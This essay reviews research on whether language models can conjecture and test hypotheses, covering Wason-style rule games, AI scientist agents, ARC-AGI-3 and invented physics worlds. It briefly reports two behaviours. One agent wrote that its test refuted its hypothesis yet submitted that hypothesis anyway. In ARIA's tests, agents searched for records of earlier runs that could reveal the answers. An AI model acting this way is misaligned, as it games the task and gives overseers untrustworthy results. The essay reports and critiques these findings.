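In all these tests, the facts needed for the explanation are in the question. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) put those facts in the training data instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on generated questions and answers about three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The data described these habits but contained no examples of them.

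The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were, for example, in German, and asked for its name. Before seeing any replies, it called itself Pangolin 49 per cent of the time. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84 per cent of the time. The model could not have copied the link between German and Pangolin from its fine-tuning data, because no German conversation there contained the name Pangolin.

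However, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style of reply. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three. Imran and colleagues point out that the names of the other two chatbots take more tokens to write, but this doesn't explain why GPT-4o was also worse at describing how they behave.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. The model already trained on text about Axolotl took four stages to reach an average of 50 per cent vowel-initial words, while an otherwise identical model without that training took seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often than before during the first few stages, but this later faded. Facts from its earlier training apparently helped it learn the new behaviour.

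Even the success with Pangolin didn't require the model to invent a hypothesis, because training had supplied all three candidates. Imran and colleagues suggest two ways it might have found the right one. It might have worked out that the speaker always replies in German and then recalled which chatbot does that. Or training might have linked the name to the idea of speaking German, so that German text triggered the name. They note that only the first process would let the model answer a question such as which chatbot would not have written these replies.

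## How models test and revise their hypotheses

A scientist, unlike someone taking a written test, has to choose what to observe next and decide whether the result counts against the current hypothesis. Chomsky and his co-authors, like Popper, consider this kind of criticism essential to thinking. A simple game from psychology shows how it can go wrong.

### A rule that is too narrow

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter said whether each fitted. They could announce a rule when they felt sure of it. The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

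The example suggests a narrower rule, so suppose your hypothesis is "even numbers that go up by two". You try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 100, 102, 104, and hear yes each time. You could go on hearing yes forever, because every set that fits your hypothesis is also in increasing order. These are positive tests, which try cases that fit your hypothesis.

To discover your mistake, you need a negative test, a case that should fail if your hypothesis is right. If 1, 3, 5 gets a yes, the numbers don't have to be even. If 1, 2, 50 also gets a yes, they don't have to go up in equal steps. If 6, 4, 2 then gets a no, you have good reason to think the order matters.

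Bayes' rule leads to the same advice. Say you give "even numbers that go up by two" a probability of 0.9 and "increasing order" 0.1. Both hypotheses predict a yes for 8, 10, 12, so hearing yes leaves the probabilities where they were. Only "increasing order" allows 1, 3, 5, so a yes to that set reduces the probability of the other hypothesis to zero. You can also calculate in advance how much information you should expect from each question. For 8, 10, 12 the answer is certain, so you should expect none. For 1, 3, 5 you should expect

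−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

A player who applied Bayes' rule perfectly but asked only about sets like 8, 10, 12 would never find the rule.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that whether a positive or negative test is more useful depends on how the hypothesis relates to the hidden rule. All the hypotheses in this table fit 2, 4, 6, and the hidden rule is still "increasing order".

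| Hypothesis | Compared with the rule | Test that can expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers that go up by two | Too narrow | Negative only (1, 3, 5 gets a yes) |
| Three different numbers | Too broad | Positive only (6, 4, 2 gets a no) |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlaps | Positive (6, 4, 2 gets a no) or negative (1, 3, 5 gets a yes) |

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 were eventually right. Those who were right the first time had made an average of 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong the first time. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe.

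### How often models look for counterexamples

Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar games to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning, for eleven results in total. A game might start with the numbers 89, 67, 2. The hidden rule could be that all the numbers are prime, that at least one is prime, that all are positive, or that no number is larger than the one before it. The same starting numbers appear in a separate game for each rule, so a player can't reliably find the rule without testing. In each of 45 rounds, the model states a guess, proposes a test and gets a yes or no answer.

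With no advice about strategy, success rates ranged from 6 per cent for the small Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Positive tests outnumbered negative ones in all eleven cases. GPT-4o found the rule in 9 of its 80 games, always with its opening guess. It made 45 tests in each of the other 71 games without finding the rule.

Gemini's 73 per cent looks almost identical to the 21 out of 29 people who eventually succeeded, but the two figures aren't comparable:

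- Wason's participants chose when to announce a rule and found out if it was wrong. The models had to guess in every round and never learned whether a guess was right.
- A model succeeded if any of its guesses was correct, even if it then changed its mind.
- People had 45 minutes and could give up, whereas the models always played 45 rounds.
- All the participants were looking for the same rule, while the models' games used sixteen.

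Models that made more negative tests tended to succeed more often. But turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33 to 41 per cent, even though its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

A side experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues supports that idea. They gave the three Qwen models, with reasoning on, a list of 12 rules that fitted the starting numbers, including the correct one. The models found the rule in 69 to 79 per cent of games with only four tests, compared with 21 to 41 per cent in the full game. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because each model had five guesses and could have scored 42 per cent by naming five rules from the list at random. Still, much of the difficulty of the full game seems to be in thinking of the right rule.

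Some of those games can be won with positive tests, so they don't isolate the mistake in Wason's example. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses games designed so that a player's early guesses will usually be too narrow. In one, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" (a bird) and "tarsius glis" (a small primate), and the hidden rule is "animals". A player who guesses "vertebrates" and asks only about other vertebrates will always hear yes. Asking about a beetle would show that the rule is broader.

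They tested 12 models on 100 such games, with up to 20 turns in each. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, with 75 per cent, while the small GPT-5-Nano managed only 12. Among models without reasoning training, the best was DeepSeek-V3.1 with 41 per cent. Positive tests made up 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and between 66 and 82 per cent of those made by the models without reasoning training. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. (A value of −1 would mean that the model with the most positive tests did worst, the next did second worst, and so on.)

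Each model also refereed its own games in a separate conversation, so a wrong ruling could have misled the player. Human checks found that most models ruled correctly 85 to 95 per cent of the time. In a statistical analysis of individual games, refereeing errors made little difference, but positive testing remained strongly associated with losing.

When the stronger models lost, they had also often proposed hypotheses about the words themselves, for example that they all started with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such hypothesis in 92 per cent of the games it lost. This is pattern-matching on surface features, as the critics would expect, but it could be a result of losing and not its cause, because a player may also turn to spelling after every sensible idea has failed.

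### Changing how models test

A more capable model might both run more negative tests and succeed more often, so a link between the two doesn't prove that the tests caused the success. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore changed the models' instructions, using two methods that psychologists had devised for people.

The first, "think in opposites", is to pick a feature of the example and try a case that is opposite in that respect. Suppose a game starts with 12, −36, −36, and you think the last two numbers have to be equal. You would try a set in which they differ, such as 2, 4, 6. If that set also fits the rule, you can drop the idea.

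In the other method, "dual goal", the player has to describe two rules. Sets that fit the hidden rule are called DAX, and all other sets are called MED. A set that doesn't fit is then an example of MED instead of a failed attempt, which may make people more willing to propose such sets.

The two methods, "think in opposites" and "dual goal", raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent for the six models that wrote out their reasoning. With "think in opposites", Qwen3-32B's success rose from 41 to 61 per cent, and its ratio of negative to positive tests rose from 0.14 to 0.54. Results were mixed for models without reasoning, whose published scores average 19 per cent success with no advice, 25 per cent with "think in opposites" and 13 per cent with "dual goal". Advice about strategy apparently helps only if a model can work out how to apply it.

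Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the tests it had proposed when advised to think in opposites, so that it would propose such tests without the advice. Its success rate on rules that weren't in the training data rose from 41 to 64 per cent.

The training also helped in a different game, in which the player puts objects on a machine to discover which of them switch it on, and whether one of those is enough or all are needed. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B solved 77 per cent of these games, up from 57 per cent before the training. The original model did even better, at 86 per cent, when the researchers simply gave it the advice. The smaller Qwen3-8B hardly improved in this game after the same kind of training, going from 32 to 34 per cent.

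Fine-tuning on a number game did help Qwen3-8B with competition mathematics, where the researchers told it when an answer was wrong and let it try up to five more times. It eventually solved 60 per cent of the problems in one set, up from 33 per cent before the fine-tuning, apparently because it had become less likely to repeat a failed approach. The larger model's improvement in mathematics was small enough to be chance.

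### Evidence that agents leave unused

Scientific work is messier than these games, in which every answer is a clear yes or no and the only task is to test hypotheses. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents working in eight scientific fields. Each agent was a language model in a harness that let it use tools repeatedly until it gave an answer. In one task, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a sample by adding reagents and performing flame tests. In others, it had to work out the structure of a molecule from its spectra, or the layout of a hidden electrical circuit from resistance measurements.

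The researchers ran the agents more than 25,000 times. The agents were reliable at simulations when they had a prescribed procedure to follow. On the hardest versions of the tasks with metals and molecules, even the best agent scored below 60 per cent.

Ríos-García and colleagues analysed 626 traces, the records of what an agent wrote and did during a run. A language model labelled each hypothesis, test, result and conclusion, and marked the links between them. In 68 per cent of the traces, the agent collected some evidence that it never used. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it didn't test. The agent revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26 per cent of the traces.

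In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept a hypothesis that its own test had contradicted, which is hard to defend. Its hypothesis was that an unknown substance was a particular isopropyl ester, so it simulated the spectrum that this molecule would produce. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

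The overall percentages are less damning than this example because they count every trace in which a behaviour occurred at least once. An agent that used 29 results and overlooked one counts towards the 68 per cent just as much as an agent that ignored everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models on the tasks, yet it left evidence unused in 81 per cent of its traces, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. It also used more tools, which gave it more results to overlook.

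Similarly, the 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often revised its hypotheses, though far from always: 41 per cent of its traces contained a revision after contrary evidence, and 23 per cent contained a contradiction that the agent left unresolved. The figures for GPT-4o were 21 and 24 per cent. A single trace can contain both a revision and an unresolved contradiction.

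The labelling may also have made the agents look worse than they were. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, labelled the traces. It was told to leave out any link it wasn't sure about, and the labelling scheme had no direct link from a result to the next test. If an agent used a result to choose its next experiment without first writing down a conclusion, the result could count as unused. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with almost 96 per cent of the labels, but checking existing labels is a poor way to find missing links.

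Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt to the demands of each task, but they don't compare the models with people. A chemist's notebook may well contain results the chemist never used, and Wason's participants were also slow to look for contrary evidence. The models are also fairly old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

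The paper's conclusion that better harnesses alone can't repair the agents' reasoning also goes further than its evidence. The choice of harness accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 per cent for the model's reasoning ability. On the harder tasks, starting agents partway through an earlier successful run helped only when the run was nearly finished. But the researchers compared two simple harnesses, and they acknowledge that they didn't test more elaborate ones.

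### Calculating beliefs and recording them

An agent might ignore evidence because it can't work out what the evidence implies. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) separately tested whether models can work this out. For one test, they generated imaginary worlds with made-up classes of protein, each with its own typical measurements. The model is given a starting probability for each class and the results of experiments, and has to state the new probabilities. Bayes' rule determines the correct answer, which the model can't have memorised.

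Filbry and colleagues report that models without written reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. In worlds where no formula gave the exact answer, the models came close to it if they could write and run code.

This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can't weigh evidence. But the researchers supplied the list of protein classes, so the test with invented proteins doesn't require a model to conjecture anything. They also asked for probabilities outright, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues observed agents that hadn't been asked to keep track of their beliefs. Both findings could therefore be right, since a model may be able to update a belief correctly when asked and still fail to do it in the middle of a long experiment.

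Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a harness that makes the agent do this. It works as follows:

1. The agent records a hypothesis, something the hypothesis predicts, and the probability that it is true.
2. The agent runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis as evidence.
3. If the result comes from a calculation or an analysis, the agent has to certify that the method was sound before it can change the probability. It gives a reason for each change.
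4. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or less.

In one study, an agent based on GPT-5.5 was given a program that estimates the energy of crystals, and asked which structure the program favours for each compound in a family, and why. The agent had some relevant knowledge of chemistry, but it could learn how this particular program behaves only by testing it.

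In one run, the agent worked by conjecture and criticism, at least according to its record. It proposed a textbook mechanism, in which the arrangement of a metal's electrons distorts the crystal around it, and gave it a probability of 0.50. Its tests lowered this to 0.14. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18, and then turned to a different explanation that became part of its final rule. It had also doubted another idea, giving it a probability of 0.45, until two tests raised this to 0.83.

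Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that used the same model and tools in an ordinary planning harness. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. However, each agent was run only three times, and the planning agent had nowhere to record a belief, so it could have updated its beliefs without any record of it. The comparison also covers only the steps the agents took, so it doesn't show that the protocol leads to better explanations.

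A more basic weakness of the protocol is that the agent sets its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may have tested those hypotheses too weakly. If the tests were too weak, the harness recorded confirmation bias. They suggest that an independent agent could check the evidence.

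Less capable models also used the protocol less fully. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36 per cent of its hypotheses unresolved. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran some calculations but never attached a result to any of them, although the protocol gave it a place to record evidence.

### Whether poor testing is a limit in principle

Poor testing doesn't look like a limit in principle, since fine-tuning or a few sentences of advice can get models to run negative tests. Generating text one token at a time therefore doesn't make such tests impossible. People have the same weakness. Most of Wason's participants were wrong the first time they announced a rule, but this doesn't prove that people can't build explanations.

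Ríos-García and colleagues also attribute the failures they found to training. They want developers to train models on the quality of their reasoning as well as on their answers. The fine-tuning experiment suggests this could work, although what the smaller model learned hardly carried over to the game with the machine.

A critic can reply that the useful advice came from psychologists who already knew what players tend to get wrong. "Think in opposites" suits a game in which the first guess is likely to be too narrow. It would be poor advice for someone whose hypothesis is too broad, because that person needs positive tests. A scientist doesn't know in advance which mistake she is making. Several reasoning models mostly chose negative tests in the games designed by Bertolazzi and colleagues, but guessing too narrowly was by far the most common mistake there. The models' success doesn't show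 that they would switch to positive tests when those were more useful.

The hidden rules in all these games also use familiar ideas, such as prime numbers and animals. A player has to think of the right idea and eliminate the wrong ones, but it never has to invent a concept. Better testing can show a model that all its current hypotheses are wrong, but the model still has to come up with the right one.

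## Finding rules and laws absent from the training data

To test whether a model can discover something unfamiliar, researchers need rules it cannot have read. Some make up games or laws of nature and keep them private. Others train a model only on old books and ask it about discoveries that came later.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, press an undo key or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning.

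The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to make recall useless. The games rely on basic ideas, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things. Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways.

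In the public game cd82, for example, the player sees a pattern in the top left corner, a container and some paint. The player has to work out that the third key turns the container, the fifth applies the paint, and the way the container is facing determines which side changes colour. A player who also guesses that the pattern is the target can reproduce it by turning the container the right way each time before applying the paint.

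The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each level, it compares the model's number of actions, a, with h, the number taken by a median player among the people who completed that level:

level score = (h / a)²

If people need 20 actions and the model needs 40, it gets 25 per cent for that level. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. A model that clears only the first level, using twice as many actions as people, therefore scores 1.7 per cent for the game.

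Ten members of the public tried each of ARC Prize's games, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

### Correct observations and false theories

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50 per cent. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, later scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. These scores came from 55 private games. A model could score about 0.43 per cent by clearing the first level of three or four of them at human speed and nothing else.

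ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. The models most often failed by making a correct observation but not turning it into a correct theory. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth step that the third key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed the fifth key applying paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container to suit the target before applying the paint, and it scored zero.

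The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a simulation of falling sand, or as a puzzle called Flood-It, and wasted actions on ideas from those games. It mistook another game, ls20, for Breakout.

An early success could reinforce a false theory. In ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them. Like Wason's players who kept hearing yes, it had evidence that fitted both its own theory and the true one.

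The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus settled on a wrong theory and confidently acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In ar25, which involves mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then moved on to ideas based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

Opus's false belief about teleporting in ka59 was a conjecture. A program that could only describe what it had seen would not have made that mistake. But critics can fairly point to the source of many of the theories. GPT-5.5, for example, was matching patterns in the narrow sense when it saw a resemblance to Breakout and adopted that game's rules.

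These diagnoses depend on what the models wrote about their reasoning, which may not be accurate. GPT-5.5 didn't reveal its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it separately in a mode that encouraged it to describe its thinking. Coding agents then compared both models' reasoning with a strategy prepared for each game, and a person checked the findings.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other uses features OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

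| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score of 62.7 per cent depends on both how many levels it finished and how many actions it took compared with people, so it is not the share of games Astra solved. A model could get about the same score by finishing every level with 26 per cent more actions than people, or by matching people on most games and making no progress on the rest.

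Both harnesses gave Astra the same games and all the information it needed to solve them. With OpenAI's features, Astra did almost as well at the lowest effort setting as at the highest. Its main difficulty with the standard harness was therefore probably keeping track of its conclusions rather than reaching them.

A harness can also contribute human insight, which would make a high score less impressive. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University whose builders had seen only three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on a different game. OpenAI's features sound more like a better memory than a strategy for these games.

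With those features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because only moves in the game count as actions, however much it thinks between them. ARC Prize also paid its human players for each game they finished, not for using fewer moves. But a program can't finish levels in so few actions by trying things at random, so Astra must have learned quickly what its actions did.

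Astra wrote its notes in its own compact notation. In one game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, a plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Another note records which cell to click for each operation. With a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Nobody had told Astra the rules, so it was using a simple form of conjecture and criticism to work them out.

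Later levels require the player to combine earlier lessons in new ways, so remembering the moves that worked before isn't enough. Astra's results are strong evidence that a language model can build a causal model of an unfamiliar system by experimenting with it. They count against Chomsky and his co-authors' claim that such programs posit no causal mechanisms. They are weaker evidence for scientific discovery, because the games are deterministic, each has a definite solution, and their rules combine ideas that people and language models already have. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

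### Possible practice on similar games

A developer can prepare a model for a private test without seeing the test. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could work for the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, which are sets of puzzles about coloured grids. A model invents millions of similar puzzles, solves them, checks the answers automatically, and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.

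The foundation believes that something like this happened with those benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. The puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the benchmark.

ARC Prize presents no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, though an outsider couldn't easily rule it out. Such training would not have supplied the rules of the private games. But it could have taught Astra a good routine for exploring small games, in which case Astra might do much worse in other settings, such as a chemistry laboratory.

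### Five invented worlds

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, starts from an objection very close to Chomsky's, that a model trained on a probability distribution may be able to find only simple variations on rules it has already seen. ARIA therefore created five virtual worlds to test models, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five laws unlike those on Earth.

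ARIA also built Albert, a harness that divides the work among several agents:

1. An explorer uses the world's instruments to make some first observations.
2. A theorist proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each.
3. A director chooses which hypothesis to test.
4. A technician runs the experiment, and the theorist starts again with the new result.

The loop ends when the director decides that the theory is complete, or after 24 hours. If the records get too long, another agent summarises them.

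The results varied widely between worlds. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in the cause-and-effect world, and GPT-5.5 missed only one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini found two. In the other three worlds, neither found more than three of the five, and some laws were not found by any model ARIA tested. Scores had risen sharply among models released over the previous six months.

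If ARIA's laws are as unusual as it says, GPT-5.5 can't have found all five laws of chemistry by remembering them. But the scoring makes it hard to tell how reliable such discoveries are. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a 30 per cent chance of finding every law in one run would have a 66 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three. ARIA also didn't penalise wrong laws, so a theory with five true laws and ten false ones would get full marks, even though a scientist reading it couldn't tell which five were true.

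The test therefore rewards conjecture much more than criticism. A fairer test would subtract points for each false law, or require the model to predict the results of new experiments.

ARIA hasn't published the laws, because it wants to keep them out of future training data, so others can't judge how strange they are. ARIA also says that when models help to generate such worlds, the worlds may suit those models. It had to isolate the runs from one another after agents looked for records of earlier attempts. Reading old records is sensible for a scientist, but here it could have let agents look up the laws instead of discovering them.

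OpenAI's features helped in the games, but additions to Albert's harness helped surprisingly little in a separate task, where Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 compounds without running too many experiments. The additions let Albert write code or remember useful strategies from earlier runs. The task was to find a good material, not to explain anything, so it doesn't show whether the same additions would help Albert discover laws.

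### A world where force produces speed

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave models written observations instead of instruments. The models couldn't run experiments, but they had to produce a theory and not just an answer. Each trial had four stages:

1. The model reads 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and proposes rules that explain them all.
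2. It rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. It uses them to predict what will happen in new situations.
4. It reviews its own work for errors.

Each stage ran in a new session that carried over only the model's final answers from earlier stages. Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in three worlds.

In the first world, force is proportional to speed (F = mv) instead of acceleration (F = ma), so a block pulled steadily reaches full speed instantly and stops as soon as the pull ends. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and a cart needs a constant push to keep moving. In the third, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second, with no deeper cause.

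| World | Found acceptable rules in stage 1 | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The first column is more relevant to whether models can propose explanations, and its results are more favourable to them. In three of the nine failures in the world where F = mv, GPT-5.5 had the right rules and made the right predictions but presented the rules in a repetitive or disorganised way. Gemini did much worse, reverting to F = ma in four of its five trials although the observations contradicted it.

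Some of these laws are more familiar than Zhang suggests. Aristotle's physics appears in many books, usually as an example of a mistake, and the difficulty is to reason within it despite that. Even F = mv resembles some motion in our world, since an object dragged slowly through honey moves at a speed roughly proportional to the force and stops almost at once when released. A model might therefore have reached the first world's rules by adapting something it had read. The result would still have some value, since Newton also adapted earlier ideas, but F = mv is a weaker test of invention than a completely new law would be.

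Some of the marking was very strict. Zhang banned words such as "gravity" and "density", and a model failed even if it mentioned a banned idea only to say it wasn't relying on it. In Aristotle's world, Claude failed one trial because it predicted how a feather would fall in a chamber with no air. Zhang expected it to reject the question, since Aristotle thought a vacuum was impossible. But that isn't among the eight conditions Zhang required the model's own rules to meet.

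### Right direction, wrong number

In Decay World, 37 of the 60 numerical predictions were correct, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The models predicted that things would shrink, but they often calculated the amount using ordinary physics, most commonly by assuming that energy was what decayed.

In one observation, a weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. This fits the rule, because a loss of 1 per cent a second leaves about 37 per cent after 100 seconds. In ordinary physics, a spring's energy depends on the square of the distance. If the energy shrinks by 1 per cent a second, the distance shrinks by only about half a per cent, and the weight still swings about 6 cm after 100 seconds. A model that makes this mistake describes the new world in words, but its calculations don't match that description.

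This is good evidence for one of the critics' worries, that a model can state an explanation without using it. But the rule can't hold for every measurable quantity. If a pendulum's swing shrinks by 1 per cent, the height it rises to shrinks by about 2 per cent, and you can measure both with a ruler. Some of the 23 errors may come from that ambiguity.

The zero in the table also exaggerates how badly the models did, because a trial counted as a failure if any prediction in it was wrong. If each numerical prediction independently had a 62 per cent chance of being right, in line with the average, all four in a trial would be right only 15 per cent of the time.

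The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. When a trial had an error in the first three stages, the model's review found no error 67 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the world. This fits the replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, in which the models often had the evidence to reject a familiar theory but kept it. Zhang tested the same two models, so neither study shows whether Astra has the same weakness.

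### New problems in known physics

In October 2026, physicists reported that Astra had solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, a leading expert would need almost a day to solve a typical problem. The physicists first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in their own solutions.

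The problems tested whether a model could apply known methods, not whether it could find new laws, so the result doesn't contradict the difficulties models had in Zhang's invented worlds. The only problem that no model solved was to find the differential equation behind a given curve. This task is closer to what Newton did with Kepler's ellipses than ordinary calculation is, but its wording was ambiguous, and a single problem is very weak evidence.

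Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, a report on the same test, describes a different remaining gap. The physicist Suvrat Raju told the outlet that current models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth investigating. The test supplied its 50 problems, so the models did not have to make that choice. The report contrasts current models with Einstein, who took the constant speed of light as a starting point for rethinking space and time.

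### Einstein's theory as an examination

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of discovery. As Zhang describes it, examiners would give an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The theory could not be in the training data, because nobody had written it yet.

The Einstein Test, a proposal from 2026, turns the idea into a more detailed procedure:

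1. Developers submit a system and describe how they train it.
2. Experts choose a historical breakthrough and assemble the knowledge available before it. The system may learn from nothing else.
3. The examiners tell the system which problems scientists of the time were trying to solve.
4. A team acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, the team supplies the result.

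The system passes if its theory is better than the historical one or formally equivalent to it. Letting the system request experiments matters because a learner with only old observations would face the limits that Pearl's hierarchy describes for anyone who can't intervene.

The third step is the hardest to do fairly. One suggested question for special relativity is why moving clocks run slow, an effect called time dilation. Nobody had observed this effect before Einstein published the theory in 1905, so a system given the question would start out knowing a large part of what Einstein had to discover.

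The cutoff date can also give away part of the answer. Einstein published the local equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which Zahavy considers the essential jump, in 1907, so a library that ends in 1911 contains it. A system could therefore pass Hassabis's version by developing Einstein's own insight. That would be remarkable physics, but testing whether a system can make the jump itself would require a library that ends before 1907.

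### Models that have read only old books

Several people have trained language models on old text alone. An early example is TimeCapsuleLLM, which the student Hayk Grigorian trained on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, the model's writing isn't consistently coherent. When it continued a sentence about 1834, it described street protests in London and mentioned Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary at the time.

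The same article gives the sceptics' view that such a model can only repeat or combine the ideas of its period. It cites the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines asking an AI in ancient Greece how to land on the Moon and being told that the Moon is a god. But the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras thought the Moon was made of earth, and a machine that had read everything would have come across his theory too. The question is whether it would choose the best explanation or the most popular one.

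Michael Hla has tried to get models trained on old text to make discoveries in physics. Hla's *GPT-1905* describes a model with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers published before 1905. The training text covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity.

Hla trained a related model, GPT-1900, with reinforcement learning on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* says the model sees evidence about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, or about the radiation from hot objects, and has to explain why its old physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

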